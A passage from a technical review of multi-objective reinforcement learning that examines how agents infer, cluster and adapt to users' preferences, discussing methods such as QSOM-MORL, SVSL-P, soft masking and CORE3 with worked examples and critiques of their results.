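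A third part consists of wants that people act on but would not endorse. A driver who speeds whenever she is late may wish she didn't, and may not want her car to learn the habit. Etzioni and Etzioni also report an experiment by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, in which most respondents wanted driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but wanted their own car to protect them as passengers. An agent would learn different utility functions from these people depending on whether it asked how cars should behave or which car they wanted to own.

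A noise model already allows for random errors in a user's answers, and asking more questions averages them out. If a user answers wrongly one time in five, independently each time, the majority of 25 answers to the same question is right more than 99.9% of the time. GUTS and MORAL do better still by asking the questions that matter most.

Asking the user repeatedly doesn't correct an error that consistently favours one objective. Suppose a driver believes on reflection that speed deserves a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.7, but behind the wheel she chooses as if the weights were 0.6 and 0.4. One option scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and another scores 1 for speed and 2 for safety. On reflection she would choose the safer option, which has a weighted total of 1.7 against 1.6. Behind the wheel she chooses the faster one, which then has a total of 2.2 against 1.4. Asking her 25 times while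 she drives only makes the agent more certain of the wrong weights.

More comparisons cannot solve this problem. Drago and colleagues call two combinations of a utility function and an answering model observationally equivalent if they produce the same answers with the same probabilities. Comparisons can at best narrow the possibilities to a group of equivalent combinations. For example, a driver who values speed and answers accurately may be equivalent to one who values safety and answers with a bias towards speed. A designer who knows about the bias can build it into the answering model, but has to learn about it from a source other than the comparisons.

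It can help to ask a different kind of question. The agent could ask the driver at home, in the evening, how she wants the car to behave when she is late. If her answers differ from her conduct, someone has to decide which should count. In her case the considered answer seems the better guide. That is less clear for the respondents who wanted self-sacrificing cars for everyone else, because they gave up nothing by answering that way. Demonstrations can also limit the damage, as they did with the vases, provided that the demonstrators agree and are worth copying. As a further precaution, the agent can show the user what it has inferred, with a few decisions that would follow, and let the user correct it. The user can then make an informed decision, but this takes some of the effort that the agent should also spare them under the user requirement.

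## Preferences that depend on the situation and differ between people

Most methods that infer preferences look for one fixed weight vector. This vector fixes the rate at which the agent trades one objective for another, though the agent can still act differently in different states because the rewards of its actions change. Suppose that running the heating or the air conditioning adds 0.3 to comfort and takes 0.4 from sustainability. With a weight of $w$ on comfort and $1-w$ on sustainability, the agent switches the device on if $0.3w > 0.4(1-w)$, which means $w > 4/7$. A user who wants the heating on in January but would do without cooling in July needs a weight above 4/7 in January and below 4/7 in July.

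An engineer could instead keep the weights fixed and change the measure of comfort, so that a degree of warmth counts for more in January. The two solutions are mathematically equivalent, since scaling a reward has the same effect as scaling its weight, but the new comfort measure would describe only this user.

### How QSOM-MORL settles dilemmas

In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) let the trade-off vary with the situation by asking the user what to do. They call a situation a dilemma when moral values conflict and every option leaves something to regret. They doubt that a machine would settle dilemmas as people want, and they think it unrealistic for users to foresee every context and describe their preferences in advance. Their algorithm, QSOM-MORL, handles the easy situations by itself and asks the user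 about dilemmas as they occur.

It extends QSOM, a single-objective algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted reward that follows from action $a$ in state $s$. Because quantities such as battery charge vary continuously, QSOM uses two self-organizing maps, small neural networks that group similar inputs, to reduce the states and actions to a limited number of typical ones.

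QSOM-MORL stores one Q-value per objective. In a training phase, several copies of the agent explore in parallel, each with its own exploration weights $\boldsymbol{\rho}$. For $m$ objectives there are $m+1$ copies: a generalist that weights all objectives equally, and one specialist per objective that gives it a weight of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 among the others. Each copy tries slightly altered versions of an action $j$ and adopts the alteration if

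$$\boldsymbol{\rho} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t + \gamma \max_{j'} \big(\boldsymbol{\rho} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s_{t+1}, j')\big) > \boldsymbol{\rho} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s_t, j)$$

that is, if the result beats what it expected from the original action. The small weights let a specialist accept an improvement elsewhere when its own objective stays level. Chaput and colleagues add that gains elsewhere cannot offset a loss on that objective, which isn't strictly true. With four objectives, a gain of 0.3 on another objective outweighs a loss of 0.01 on the main one.

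After training, the agent pools the actions of all copies. For each action and objective, it computes a satisfaction ratio between 0 and 1 by dividing the Q-value by what it would be if every reward were the highest possible. The user sets "ethical thresholds" for these ratios and may give alternatives, such as at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. An action is acceptable if it meets every condition of at least one alternative, and a situation is a dilemma if no known action is acceptable. For example, if three actions have ecology and well-being ratios of (0.70, 0.55), (0.85, 0.45) and (0.50, 0.90), none meets either alternative, so the agent has to ask the user. If the first action scored 0.60 on well-being, the agent could take it without asking.

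Whether a dilemma arises depends on the user and the agent's skill as well as the situation. A user who sets every threshold to zero never sees a dilemma, while an agent that has explored poorly will report dilemmas that could be resolved by a better action it has not found.

When a dilemma occurs, the agent removes dominated actions and near-duplicates, whose parameters all differ by less than, say, 3%. A graphical interface shows the remaining actions with their parameters and their Q-values for each objective. The user picks one and defines a context for it by setting a lower and upper bound for every quantity the agent observes. If a later dilemma falls within all the bounds, the agent repeats the chosen action. If no context covers the dilemma, the agent asks the user again. Chaput and colleagues rejected automatic grouping of dilemmas because users may disagree about which ones are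 alike, and the designer would have to decide this for them by choosing a distance measure.

### A neighbourhood that shares electricity

The tests of QSOM-MORL used a simulated smart grid. *Chapter 3 Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, from the thesis behind this work, explains why the simulator doesn't use trolley problems. Philosophers invented those to bring out distinctions such as the one between killing and letting die, and they are not realistic cases for training an agent. Everyday situations also raise moral requirements, which are often easy to meet. For example, a household should not take more energy than it needs, even when there is plenty.

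Each agent manages a household, an office or a school. The hourly energy needs come from public data on buildings in Anchorage. Every building has solar panels and a battery, and the neighbourhood shares a local source such as a hydroelectric plant. At each step, the agent chooses how much energy to consume from the local grid, store from it, give back to it, consume from the battery, buy from the national grid and sell to the national grid. It observes eleven quantities, including its battery charge, the hour, the energy available locally and how evenly comfort is spread across the buildings. The four objectives are well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. The simulator counts an action as sustainable if it avoids trade with the national grid.

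In their first experiment, Chaput and colleagues checked whether training had produced a good variety of actions. After 10,000 training steps, they drew 20 random weight vectors and let one agent follow each for another 10,000 steps. Every policy scored almost perfectly on at least one objective, but there were clear trade-offs. For example, one policy reached about 0.8 on both well-being and affordability but had the lowest equity score, about 0.4. All 20 policies scored around 0.2 out of 1 on sustainability, either because the agents had failed to find more sustainable actions or because the simulator offers few. A user who required at least half the maximum sustainability score would probably face a dilemma at nearly every step.

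In the second experiment, one of the three authors played the user for 10,000 steps. This user had to define 42 contexts, most of them near the start. The number of later dilemmas that no context covered dropped sharply within the first 50 steps. Filtering out dominated actions reduced the 45 known actions to an average of 16, and then filtering out near-duplicates left an average of 4. The user never had to choose among more than 7 actions.

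### Are actions easier to choose than weights?

Chaput and colleagues argue that users understand a choice between actions better than a list of weights. Weights are an awkward control because a large change in them can leave the policy the same, while a small change can alter it completely. For the robot taxi with two neighbourhoods, three rides in A is the best policy at any weight on A from 0.4 to 1, but just below 0.4 the best policy is to spend the whole run in B. A user who picks an action at least sees what the agent will do next.

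But users of QSOM-MORL still have to work with numbers. The thresholds are percentages. A context has up to 22 bounds, so 42 contexts could require 924 bounds. An action is a list of six energy amounts, and users see its later effects only as the agent's estimates.

Contexts also work only if the agent observes what matters to the user. Chaput and colleagues introduce contexts with the example of people who can't stand the cold and might put their well-being before ecology in winter. But the simulator's eleven observations include neither the season nor the outdoor temperature, so these people couldn't define a context for winter there.

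The experiment's only participant, who had helped to design the system, covered most dilemmas with a few dozen answers. The experiment included no ordinary users and nobody who set weights for comparison, so it doesn't show whether ordinary users would find giving these answers easier than setting weights. Chaput and colleagues call for studies with several non-experts.

### What a value means and how much it matters

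When several people share an agent, averaging their weights can serve some of them badly. If one resident gives neighbourhood A a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the taxi still makes three rides in A under the average of 0.5, as the first resident wanted.

People may also disagree about what a value means. Suppose a car can either brake hard for a pedestrian or steer smoothly past, and two passengers both prefer that it steer past. The first admits that braking is safer but cares more about comfort. The second thinks that braking hard is less safe, because safety includes the safety of the passengers. An agent that asks only which option they prefer can't tell them apart, and may wrongly conclude that the second passenger cares little about safety.

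*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement about what values mean from disagreement about how much each value matters. A grounding gives values their meaning by ranking runs according to how well they serve each value. It is represented by a reward vector $\mathbf{R}$ with one component per value. Each person's value system ranks runs overall and is represented by a weight vector over those components.

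Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people within a society nearly agree on what values mean, and give medicine as an example of a field where they do. They expect the weights people give to those values to vary much more, though with patterns among social groups. Their method therefore learns one reward vector for everyone and one weight vector for each cluster of like-minded people. For each pair of runs, a person says which run serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. The two passengers would disagree about which run serves safety better.

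### Learning the value systems of a society

The method scores its results by discordance, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. Three measures follow from it:

- Coherence is one minus the average discordance between the learned meaning of a value and each person's own understanding of it.
- Representativeness is one minus the average discordance between each person's overall preferences and the value system of that person's cluster.
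- Conciseness is the discordance between the two most similar clusters, so it is low when two clusters are nearly redundant.

With $\beta$ as the assignment of people to clusters and $\mathbf{W}$ as the clusters' weight vectors, the goal is

$$\min_{\beta, \mathbf{W}} \frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}} \quad \text{subject to } \mathbf{R} \text{ having the highest possible coherence}$$

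The constraint puts meaning first, because weights say little if the measures they apply to are wrong. The algorithm, SVSL-P, works as follows:

1. It fits a reward vector and a first set of clusters to stored comparisons until coherence and representativeness reach a target, which was 0.85 in the tests.
2. It explores the environment, at each step using the weights of a randomly chosen cluster.
3. At regular intervals, it asks a random group of people about new pairs of runs from this exploration.
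4. It moves each person to the cluster that best predicts their answers, then adjusts the rewards and weights by gradient descent. If no weight differs by 0.05 or more between two clusters, it merges them into the larger one.
5. Throughout, it trains a single policy network that takes a weight vector as input, so each cluster gets its own policy.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on two simulated societies. In the firefighter environment, which has 400 states, agents evacuate a burning building and put out the fire. The two values are professionalism, which favours best practice, and proximity, which favours saving lives above all else. For instance, learning about the building before acting scores 1.0 for professionalism and -0.5 for proximity. This society had 15 simulated people, three for each of five weight vectors. In the car environment, a car on a road grid must balance achievement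 (reaching its destination), safety for pedestrians and comfort on bumpy roads. This society had 28 people with 14 weight vectors.

The table compares SVSL-P with two other algorithms over ten runs each. SVSL is an earlier version that learns only from stored comparisons. PbMORL learns rewards and policies for all weights but doesn't form clusters, so the researchers assigned each person to the best of a set of evenly spaced weight vectors. Utility loss is the most utility a user could lose by choosing from the clusters' policies instead of from a reference Pareto front.

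| Environment and method | Representativeness | Coherence, averaged over values | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.17 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.892 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, SVSL | 0.915 | 0.859 | 46.65 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 0.908 | 0.839 | 1.52 |
| Car, PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.761 | 1.78 |
| Car, SVSL | 0.771 | 0.695 | 18.56 |

SVSL's results with the firefighters show why asking during exploration matters. It predicted more than 90% of unseen comparisons correctly, but its policies were useless because its rewards were unreliable in the situations the policies led to. SVSL-P clearly outperformed PbMORL for the firefighters, but its advantage for the car was small, with a difference in utility loss well within the variation between runs. SVSL-P found four or five clusters of firefighters, close to the true five, and four to six clusters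 for the 14 value systems in the car environment. Its policies were usually close to the best ones but didn't match them. For the firefighters, only 47% of the cluster weights led to a policy on the true Pareto front.

The tests have two limitations. Every simulated person in a society had the same grounding, so the tests never included the disagreements about what a value means that the method is designed to register. The method also asked far more questions than real people could answer. In the firefighter test, it asked 11 simulated people about 300 pairs of runs every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That comes to about 88,000 pairs per person, each with three judgements, which would take six working weeks at ten seconds a pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications need fewer questions.

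Their method also keeps each person's weights the same in every situation. They suggest future work on switching between value systems under identifiable conditions, which would bring the method closer to QSOM-MORL's contexts.

### Users who cannot rank two options

Both methods assume that users can decide. QSOM-MORL requires a choice in every new dilemma and repeats it in the same way whether the user was hesitant or sure. SVSL-P lets users prefer one of two runs or declare them equal, so someone who is torn can only choose "equal".

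Being torn between two options is different from finding them equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But a passenger who is torn between a fast ride and a safe one will usually still be torn if the fast ride becomes a second faster. A utility function of the usual kind, which gives each option a single number, cannot represent this passenger's preferences. If the two numbers differ, one ride is already better, and if they are equal, the extra second makes the fast ride better.

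The economic theory that Drago and colleagues draw on allows for people who cannot compare some options. Standard utility theory assumes completeness, the ability of a rational person to compare any two options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern questioned this assumption in 1947, and Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it in 1962. Efe Ok later showed that incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions, where the person prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree.

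For linear utilities, this could mean a range of weights. Suppose any weight from 0.2 to 0.5 on the first objective seems reasonable to a user. The user can't rank (3, 1) against (1, 2), because the weight at which the two tie, 1/3, lies within that range. But they prefer (3, 1) to (1, 1.2), because (3, 1) is better at every weight above 1/11.

Behavioural research supports the idea. Drago and colleagues cite Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who showed in 1992 that people are more likely to postpone a decision when the options conflict. They also cite a 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. Still, a refusal to choose doesn't prove that someone's preferences are incomplete. The person may refuse because they lack information or find the question ambiguous, and would rank the options if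 someone explained them. Drago and colleagues acknowledge such refusals, but their model covers only those caused by genuine conflict.

Treating users who are torn between two options as indifferent distorts the weights inferred for them. If a user calls (3, 1) and (1, 2) equal, the weight on the first objective must be 1/3. If the same user also calls (3, 1) and (0, 7) equal, it must be 2/3. Any weight between these two predicts that the user prefers one option in each pair, although the user has no preference in either.

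The answer "incomparable" avoids this distortion but still leaves the agent with incomplete information. Drago and colleagues prove that, in their model, comparisons with all four answers reveal the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also reveal each one, but not which is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many reward vectors fit the same answers. With more than three, the guarantees on Pareto optimality largely disappear, and the smart grid has four. Separate questions about each value, like those in SVSL-P, would supply much of the missing information but require more work from the user.

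The agent must act even when its user can't rank the options. Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that someone with incomplete preferences can rationally choose any option if they don't prefer another one to it. An agent can follow this rule, but it shouldn't then record its choice as the user's preference.

### A person who fits no cluster

SVSL-P places everyone in the cluster that predicts their answers best, however poor the prediction is. This does little harm to people whose weights are only slightly unusual. Someone with very unusual weights could in principle get their own cluster, since the objective sets no minimum size, but the objective rewards this very little. Suppose that 99 people in a society of 100 have a representativeness of 0.97 and the last has 0.5, meaning that the cluster predicts their choices no better than a coin toss. The average is 0.965. Serving the last person as well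 as everyone else would raise it by less than 0.005, half the standard deviation between runs in the firefighter test.

The agent could fairly easily accommodate someone who differs only in weights. The policy network accepts any weight vector, so the agent could use that person's own, although it may perform less well with weights far from the clusters it was trained on. A designer could also report the worst individual fit alongside the average, so that a good average doesn't hide a poor fit for one person.

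A person whose concern is missing from the list of values is harder to help. For example, a firefighter might rather lose a building than see a colleague injured. In the simulation, attacking a strong fire without equipment injures the firefighter, but the rewards include a specific penalty only for incapacitation. Because the professionalism reward favours preparing equipment, the method would probably place her in the cluster that weights professionalism most. Her concern for injuries would then be recorded as a concern for procedure, and the resulting policy would allow injuries that she would find unacceptable. Giving her a separate cluster would not help, because no weighting of professionalism and proximity represents her preference. If she asked for a separate measure of injuries, the method would still have to learn a single meaning for it from the whole society. The agent would also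 have to handle an objective it had never been trained on.

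## Adapting to changes in users and in society

If the firefighters agreed to count injuries, their agent would have to learn an objective that was missing from its reward vector. Most changes are smaller. A passenger who is suddenly late for a train still cares about speed, cost and comfort, but weights them differently. Some changes fall in between. A commuter who used to trade comfort for speed at a fixed rate may come to want a minimum of comfort before considering speed. The objectives are the same, but no weight vector describes the new preference, because the utility function is no longer linear.

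The adaptivity requirement covers new weights on the objectives, new shapes of the utility function and new objectives, and there are different methods for each. All three changes carry a risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which what a neural network learns for new preferences can overwrite what it learned for earlier ones.

### New weights on the same objectives

An agent that already holds a convex coverage set can look up the best policy for any new weights. Often there is no time to compute such a set beforehand, and the agent has to learn while the weights are changing. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a solution that Natarajan and Tadepalli published in 2005. Whenever the weights change, the agent stores its current policy together with that policy's value vector. From the set $\Pi$ of stored policies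 it then picks the one that scores best under the new weights $\mathbf{w}'$,

$$\pi_{\text{init}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \cdot \mathbf{w}'$$

and continues learning from there. Suppose a car has stored a fast policy worth (10, 2) on speed and comfort and a gentle one worth (3, 9). For a new passenger with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the fast policy scores 5.2 and the gentle one 6.6. The car starts with the gentle policy and may improve it to, say, (6, 8), which scores 7.2. Choosing the starting point takes one multiplication per stored policy and no driving.

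This worked for problems with few states, where the agent could keep its values in a table. An agent that sees the world through a camera needs a neural network, and Abels and colleagues use a single network for all weights. Their conditioned network takes the weight vector as an input alongside the image and outputs one Q-value per objective. To prevent forgetting, it trains on every stored experience twice, once under the current weights $\mathbf{w}_t$ and once under weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ drawn at random from those it has met before. The loss for one experience is

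$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_t} - \mathbf{Q}(a,s;\mathbf{w}_t)| + |\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_j} - \mathbf{Q}(a,s;\mathbf{w}_j)|\,\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the reward plus the discounted Q-values of the best next action under $\mathbf{w}$.

A second problem is that after a month of driving gently, an agent's stored experiences are mostly gentle trips, from which it can learn little about driving fast. Abels and colleagues therefore add a memory that selects for variety. It gives priority to runs whose returns are far from those of the other stored runs. It keeps or discards runs whole, because removing a step would break the link between an action and its later reward.

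They tested both ideas on Minecart, a simulation in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and sells them at a base while trying to save fuel. The value of each ore changes over time. The varied memory improved every algorithm in the comparison. Only the conditioned network both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes and found optimal policies when changes came regularly.

### Adjusting the policy after learning

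An agent with a finished set of policies can also follow its user without any further learning. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose that it should work out the new weights from the user's reactions. The agent starts with a default policy, or with the last one that suited a familiar user. After each run it observes signals such as facial expression or tone of voice, reviews its own behaviour and selects another policy if something seems wrong. One version of the update for objective $i$ is

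$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\hat{\zeta}\,(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}) - \tau_i$$

where $\hat{\zeta}$ is the strength of the reaction (negative for displeasure), $\alpha_i$ a scaling factor and $\tau_i$ a threshold. Suppose a passenger winces, so that $\hat{\zeta} = -1.5$, and set $\alpha_i = 1$ and $\tau_i = 0.2$. If comfort was 0.4 and should ideally have been 0.9, its update is 0.75 - 0.2 = 0.55. If speed was 0.8 against an ideal of 0.9, its update is 0.15 - 0.2 = -0.05. The agent blames the objective that fell furthest short, and shifts towards comfort. As written, the formula also subtracts 0.2 from both objectives when the passenger doesn't react at all, so a working version would presumably ignore changes below the threshold.

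The agent can then re-rank all its policies or move in small steps, which Harland and colleagues call steering, after 2017 work by Vamplew and others that includes the Q-steering algorithm. In steering, the agent moves along the Pareto front to the nearest policy, or mixture of policies, in the direction of the update. Passengers may find this less unsettling than a sudden change of style, but it is slow when they need a large change. Like the coin-tossing taxi, a mixture may also give the right average over many runs without getting any single run right.

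Developers can adjust language models in a similar way. Rewarded soups, a 2023 method by Ramé and colleagues, trains one copy of a model per objective and averages the copies' parameters in proportions the user chooses. Rewards-in-Context, published by Yang and colleagues in 2024, trains one model on texts labelled with their scores on each objective, so that a user can request particular scores in the prompt. Both methods let the user change the balance between objectives, such as humour and harmlessness, without retraining the model, but only if it was trained on those objectives.

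*Adaptive Alignment* contains no experiments, and its approach depends on reading users' reactions correctly. A passenger who winces, for example, may be reacting to a text message rather than to the ride. Even a correct reading comes too late to improve the ride that provoked the reaction, and Harland and colleagues admit that the agent will always be one step behind. They recommend explanations and, where harm has occurred, reparations.

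### A new shape of utility function

Storing policies is less promising when utility is non-linear. A finite set of policies can cover all linear utilities, but non-linear ones may need the whole Pareto front, which can contain infinitely many policies. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow the agent only one network of fixed size. The environment and its objectives stay the same while the agent meets a sequence of utility functions $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and trains on each for a fixed number of steps. The agent knows the current function but not future ones or the length of the sequence, and it keeps no record of past ones. It is in use from the first step, with no earlier exploration phase. The criterion is ESR, because a good run under one preference can hardly make up for a bad run under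 another.

Conditioning the network on the utility function, as Abels and colleagues did with weights, is harder here because a non-linear function has no short list of parameters. Soft masking turns the function into a grid of numbers and uses the grid to dampen parts of the network:

1. It rescales the returns so that each objective runs from 0 to 1. This requires at least an estimate of the best and worst possible return on each.
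2. It divides the space of returns into $r^d$ equal cells, where $d$ is the number of objectives and $r$ the resolution.
3. It computes the average utility in each cell.
4. It arranges these averages in a matrix $\mathbf{M}$ of the same size as a layer's weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and fills the remaining places with ones.
5. It multiplies the two matrices entry by entry whenever the network computes an output, so that the layer's output is $\sigma((\mathbf{M} \odot \mathbf{W})\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b})$ instead of $\sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b})$. Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the input from the previous layer, $\mathbf{b}$ a vector of constants and $\sigma$ the activation function.

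In a layer with six weights, two objectives and a resolution of 2, for example, the mask is (0.17, 0.25, 0.25, 0.67, 1, 1) if utility is the minimum of the two objectives. The first four values are the average utilities of the four cells. If utility is the mean of the objectives, the mask is (0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1). The last two weights are unscaled for every user, while the first four are scaled according to the user's preference. The network therefore uses its weights in similar ways for similar preferences, and training on one preference can help with another like it.

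The grid gets coarser as the number of objectives grows. A layer with 4,096 weights allows 64 steps per objective with two objectives, 16 with three and 4 with six.

Deschamps and colleagues added the mask to expected utility policy gradient, a learner for ESR that adjusts its policy according to the utility of complete runs. They compared it with the unmodified learner and with two standard remedies for forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Context-dependent gating switches off a different random part of the network for each task. They used random utility functions in which more of an objective never lowered utility. The table gives the average utility at the end of training over 30 such functions for deep sea treasure and 100 for the others.

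| Environment | Objectives | Unmodified learner | With consolidation | With gating | With soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure | 2 | 0.420 | not tested | not tested | 0.460 |
| Four-room | 3 | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

In four-room, an agent crosses four rooms and collects objects of three shapes on the way. After training on 20 utility functions, the masked agent was clearly the best at serving preferences from the wider set. Its final score was almost 20% above its own training average, while the unmodified learner and the learner with consolidation finished slightly below theirs. The masked agent's advantage in Minecart and deep sea treasure was small.

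### How the metrics missed a stuck agent

In the fruit tree environment, an agent turns left or right seven times and receives a fruit with six nutritional values. Every agent settled on a policy for the first utility function and then stopped changing. The agent with consolidation scored much higher than the others only because it had settled on a better policy. Deschamps and colleagues think the extra penalty term helped it explore at the start, since other penalty terms had a similar effect.

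The usual measures of continual learning hardly registered this. They come from a matrix in which $U_{i,j}$ is the utility an agent reaches on function $u_j$ after training up to function $u_i$. For the masked agent in deep sea treasure, where a submarine balances the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it, the matrix was:

| After training up to | Tested on $u_1$ | Tested on $u_2$ | Tested on $u_3$ |
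|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| $u_2$ | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| $u_3$ | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Backward transfer measures what later training does to earlier abilities:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i=2}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} (U_{i,j} - U_{j,j})$$

Backward transfer in this example is the average of -0.02, 0.07 and 0.06, or about 0.04, so the agent got slightly better at old preferences. A negative value would have meant forgetting. Forward transfer measures performance on preferences the agent has not trained on yet. It is the average of the entries above the diagonal, which is 0.33 here.

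An agent that picks the same fruit whatever its user wants has zero backward transfer, because each column of its matrix contains a single repeated number, so it seems to have forgotten nothing. Its forward transfer is positive, because utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the measure subtracts no baseline. A third measure, running average utility, covers all the functions the agent has met so far and is recalculated after each new one. In a sequence of 20, the first function therefore counts 20 times as much as the last, which overstates how well an agent adapts if it got stuck on an early success.

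A comparison over time did reveal the problem. The average utility over the wider set of preferences did not change during training, so the agents had learned nothing that transferred. Deschamps and colleagues conclude that the field needs better measures. Their figures for final average utility should also be treated with caution. They define it as the mean of the bottom row, which is 0.43 in the matrix above, but report 0.356, which is close to the mean of the last column.

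### A new objective

Adding an objective makes the reward vector longer. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that meets a sequence of tasks, each with its own objectives. Old reward signals may also disappear. For example, a car's lane sensor may fail, although passengers still expect the car to stay in its lane. The agent receives rewards only for the current objectives but is tested on every objective it has had.

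CORE3 gives the network a shared body and a separate output, or head, for each objective. For each new objective, it adds a head and keeps the rest of the network, so the agent doesn't have to relearn how to drive. A small recurrent network converts the weight vector, whose length varies with the number of objectives, into an input of fixed length.

A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the reward for each objective from the state and action. When an objective's reward signal is no longer available, the prediction replaces it. For example, if a car first learned speed and comfort and is now learning comfort and low emissions, it trains on a vector containing the predicted reward for speed and the measured rewards for comfort and emissions. This lets it train for all three objectives on current roads without storing old trips.

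The quality of this practice depends on the reward model. If no predicted reward is ever wrong by more than $\delta$, then predicted and true returns differ by at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$ for any policy and any weights. The model can overrate the policy it recommends by that much and underrate the truly best one by as much again, so the loss is at most

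$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 2, while rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100. But nobody can measure $\delta$ in a real car, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried.

Li and colleagues tested CORE3 on sequences of five tasks with two objectives each, in the fruit tree, a grid world and two simulated robots, Ant and Hopper. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of value vectors that the agent's policies dominate, and scaled the results so that plain fine-tuning scores 1. The method CLEAR stores and replays old experiences. The last column shows CORE3 with access to the true rewards.

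| Environment | CLEAR | CORE3 | CORE3 with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 4.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Ant | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Hopper | 2.03 | 8.23 | 7.84 |

Li and colleagues report that CORE3 outperforms the best rival by 171%. This is the difference between their average improvements over fine-tuning, 293% for CORE3 and 122% for the rival. Most of it comes from Hopper, where CLEAR's results varied enormously between runs. In the other three environments, the averages are 150% and 128%. The more convincing evidence is that predicted rewards worked nearly as well as true ones everywhere except Ant. Old skills also helped with new objectives. When Ant had to learn to move in a new direction, CORE3 started with a better set of policies than an agent learning from scratch had at the end.

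CORE3 handles only linear utilities, and its reward model preserves an objective as it was when the reward signal disappeared. If people later change their minds about what counts as comfortable, the agent will keep training on the old definition.

### Changed morals without an announcement

The most direct attempt to imitate a change in society's morals uses a single reward and changes it during the run without telling the agents. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, tested this on the simulated neighbourhood that shares electricity. For the first 2,000 steps, the agents earned rewards only for avoiding over-consumption. After that, the reward was the average of the over-consumption and equity rewards. A harder version added comfort to the average after 6,000 steps.

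The algorithms were QSOM, which the previous section described, and QDSOM, a variant whose maps adjust less where they already represent the data well. Both keep exploring and learning at a constant rate, because an agent whose behaviour has settled cannot detect a change in the rules. Most learning algorithms instead explore less over time so that their behaviour settles.

Chaput and colleagues compared them with DDPG, a standard deep learning algorithm for continuous actions, and its multi-agent extension MADDPG. In the harder version, QSOM scored between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1 across four settings, DDPG between 0.71 and 0.82, and MADDPG between 0.62 and 0.72.

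These scores are averages over whole runs, so they reflect both adaptation and general skill. In the smaller neighbourhood with seasonal data, QSOM beat DDPG by 0.87 to 0.68 on over-consumption alone, when there was no change to adapt to. The larger neighbourhood with daily data is a better test, because the two algorithms were about equally good there at over-consumption (0.89 and 0.90) and at equity (1.00 each). With two changes of reward, QSOM led by 0.88 to 0.79. Chaput and colleagues tested no other environment.

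The first change may also have required little adaptation. They point out that an agent can avoid over-consumption by consuming nothing. Equity is also high if all buildings are equally uncomfortable, so a neighbourhood that already consumed little could carry on almost as before. The comfort objective rules this out. The tests never returned to an earlier reward, so they don't show whether the agents could still perform well on it.

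### What people still supply

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, the review from October 2026, measures such methods against an agent that learns throughout a single life, with no resets and no outside signal to its learning algorithm that one task has ended and another begun. The agent may still take instructions, such as a passenger saying that she is in a hurry.

By this standard, people still do much of the adapting. Soft masking and CORE3 both receive the current preferences from outside. As *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out, CORE3 also needs a signal that the task has changed, and its network grows with every new objective. Someone has to build the reward signal for each new objective before CORE3 can learn it. QSOM doesn't need to be told that the task has changed, but its designers rewrote its reward by hand.

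Some single-objective methods do cope with unannounced changes. PT-DQN, by Anand and Precup, calculates each action's value as the sum of a slow estimate, which captures what stays true across situations, and a fast one, which corrects it for current conditions. It learned in one uninterrupted run while the rewards changed on a schedule it wasn't given. However, the rewards it received reflected each change directly, whereas an agent can learn about a user's preferences only from the user's words and behaviour.

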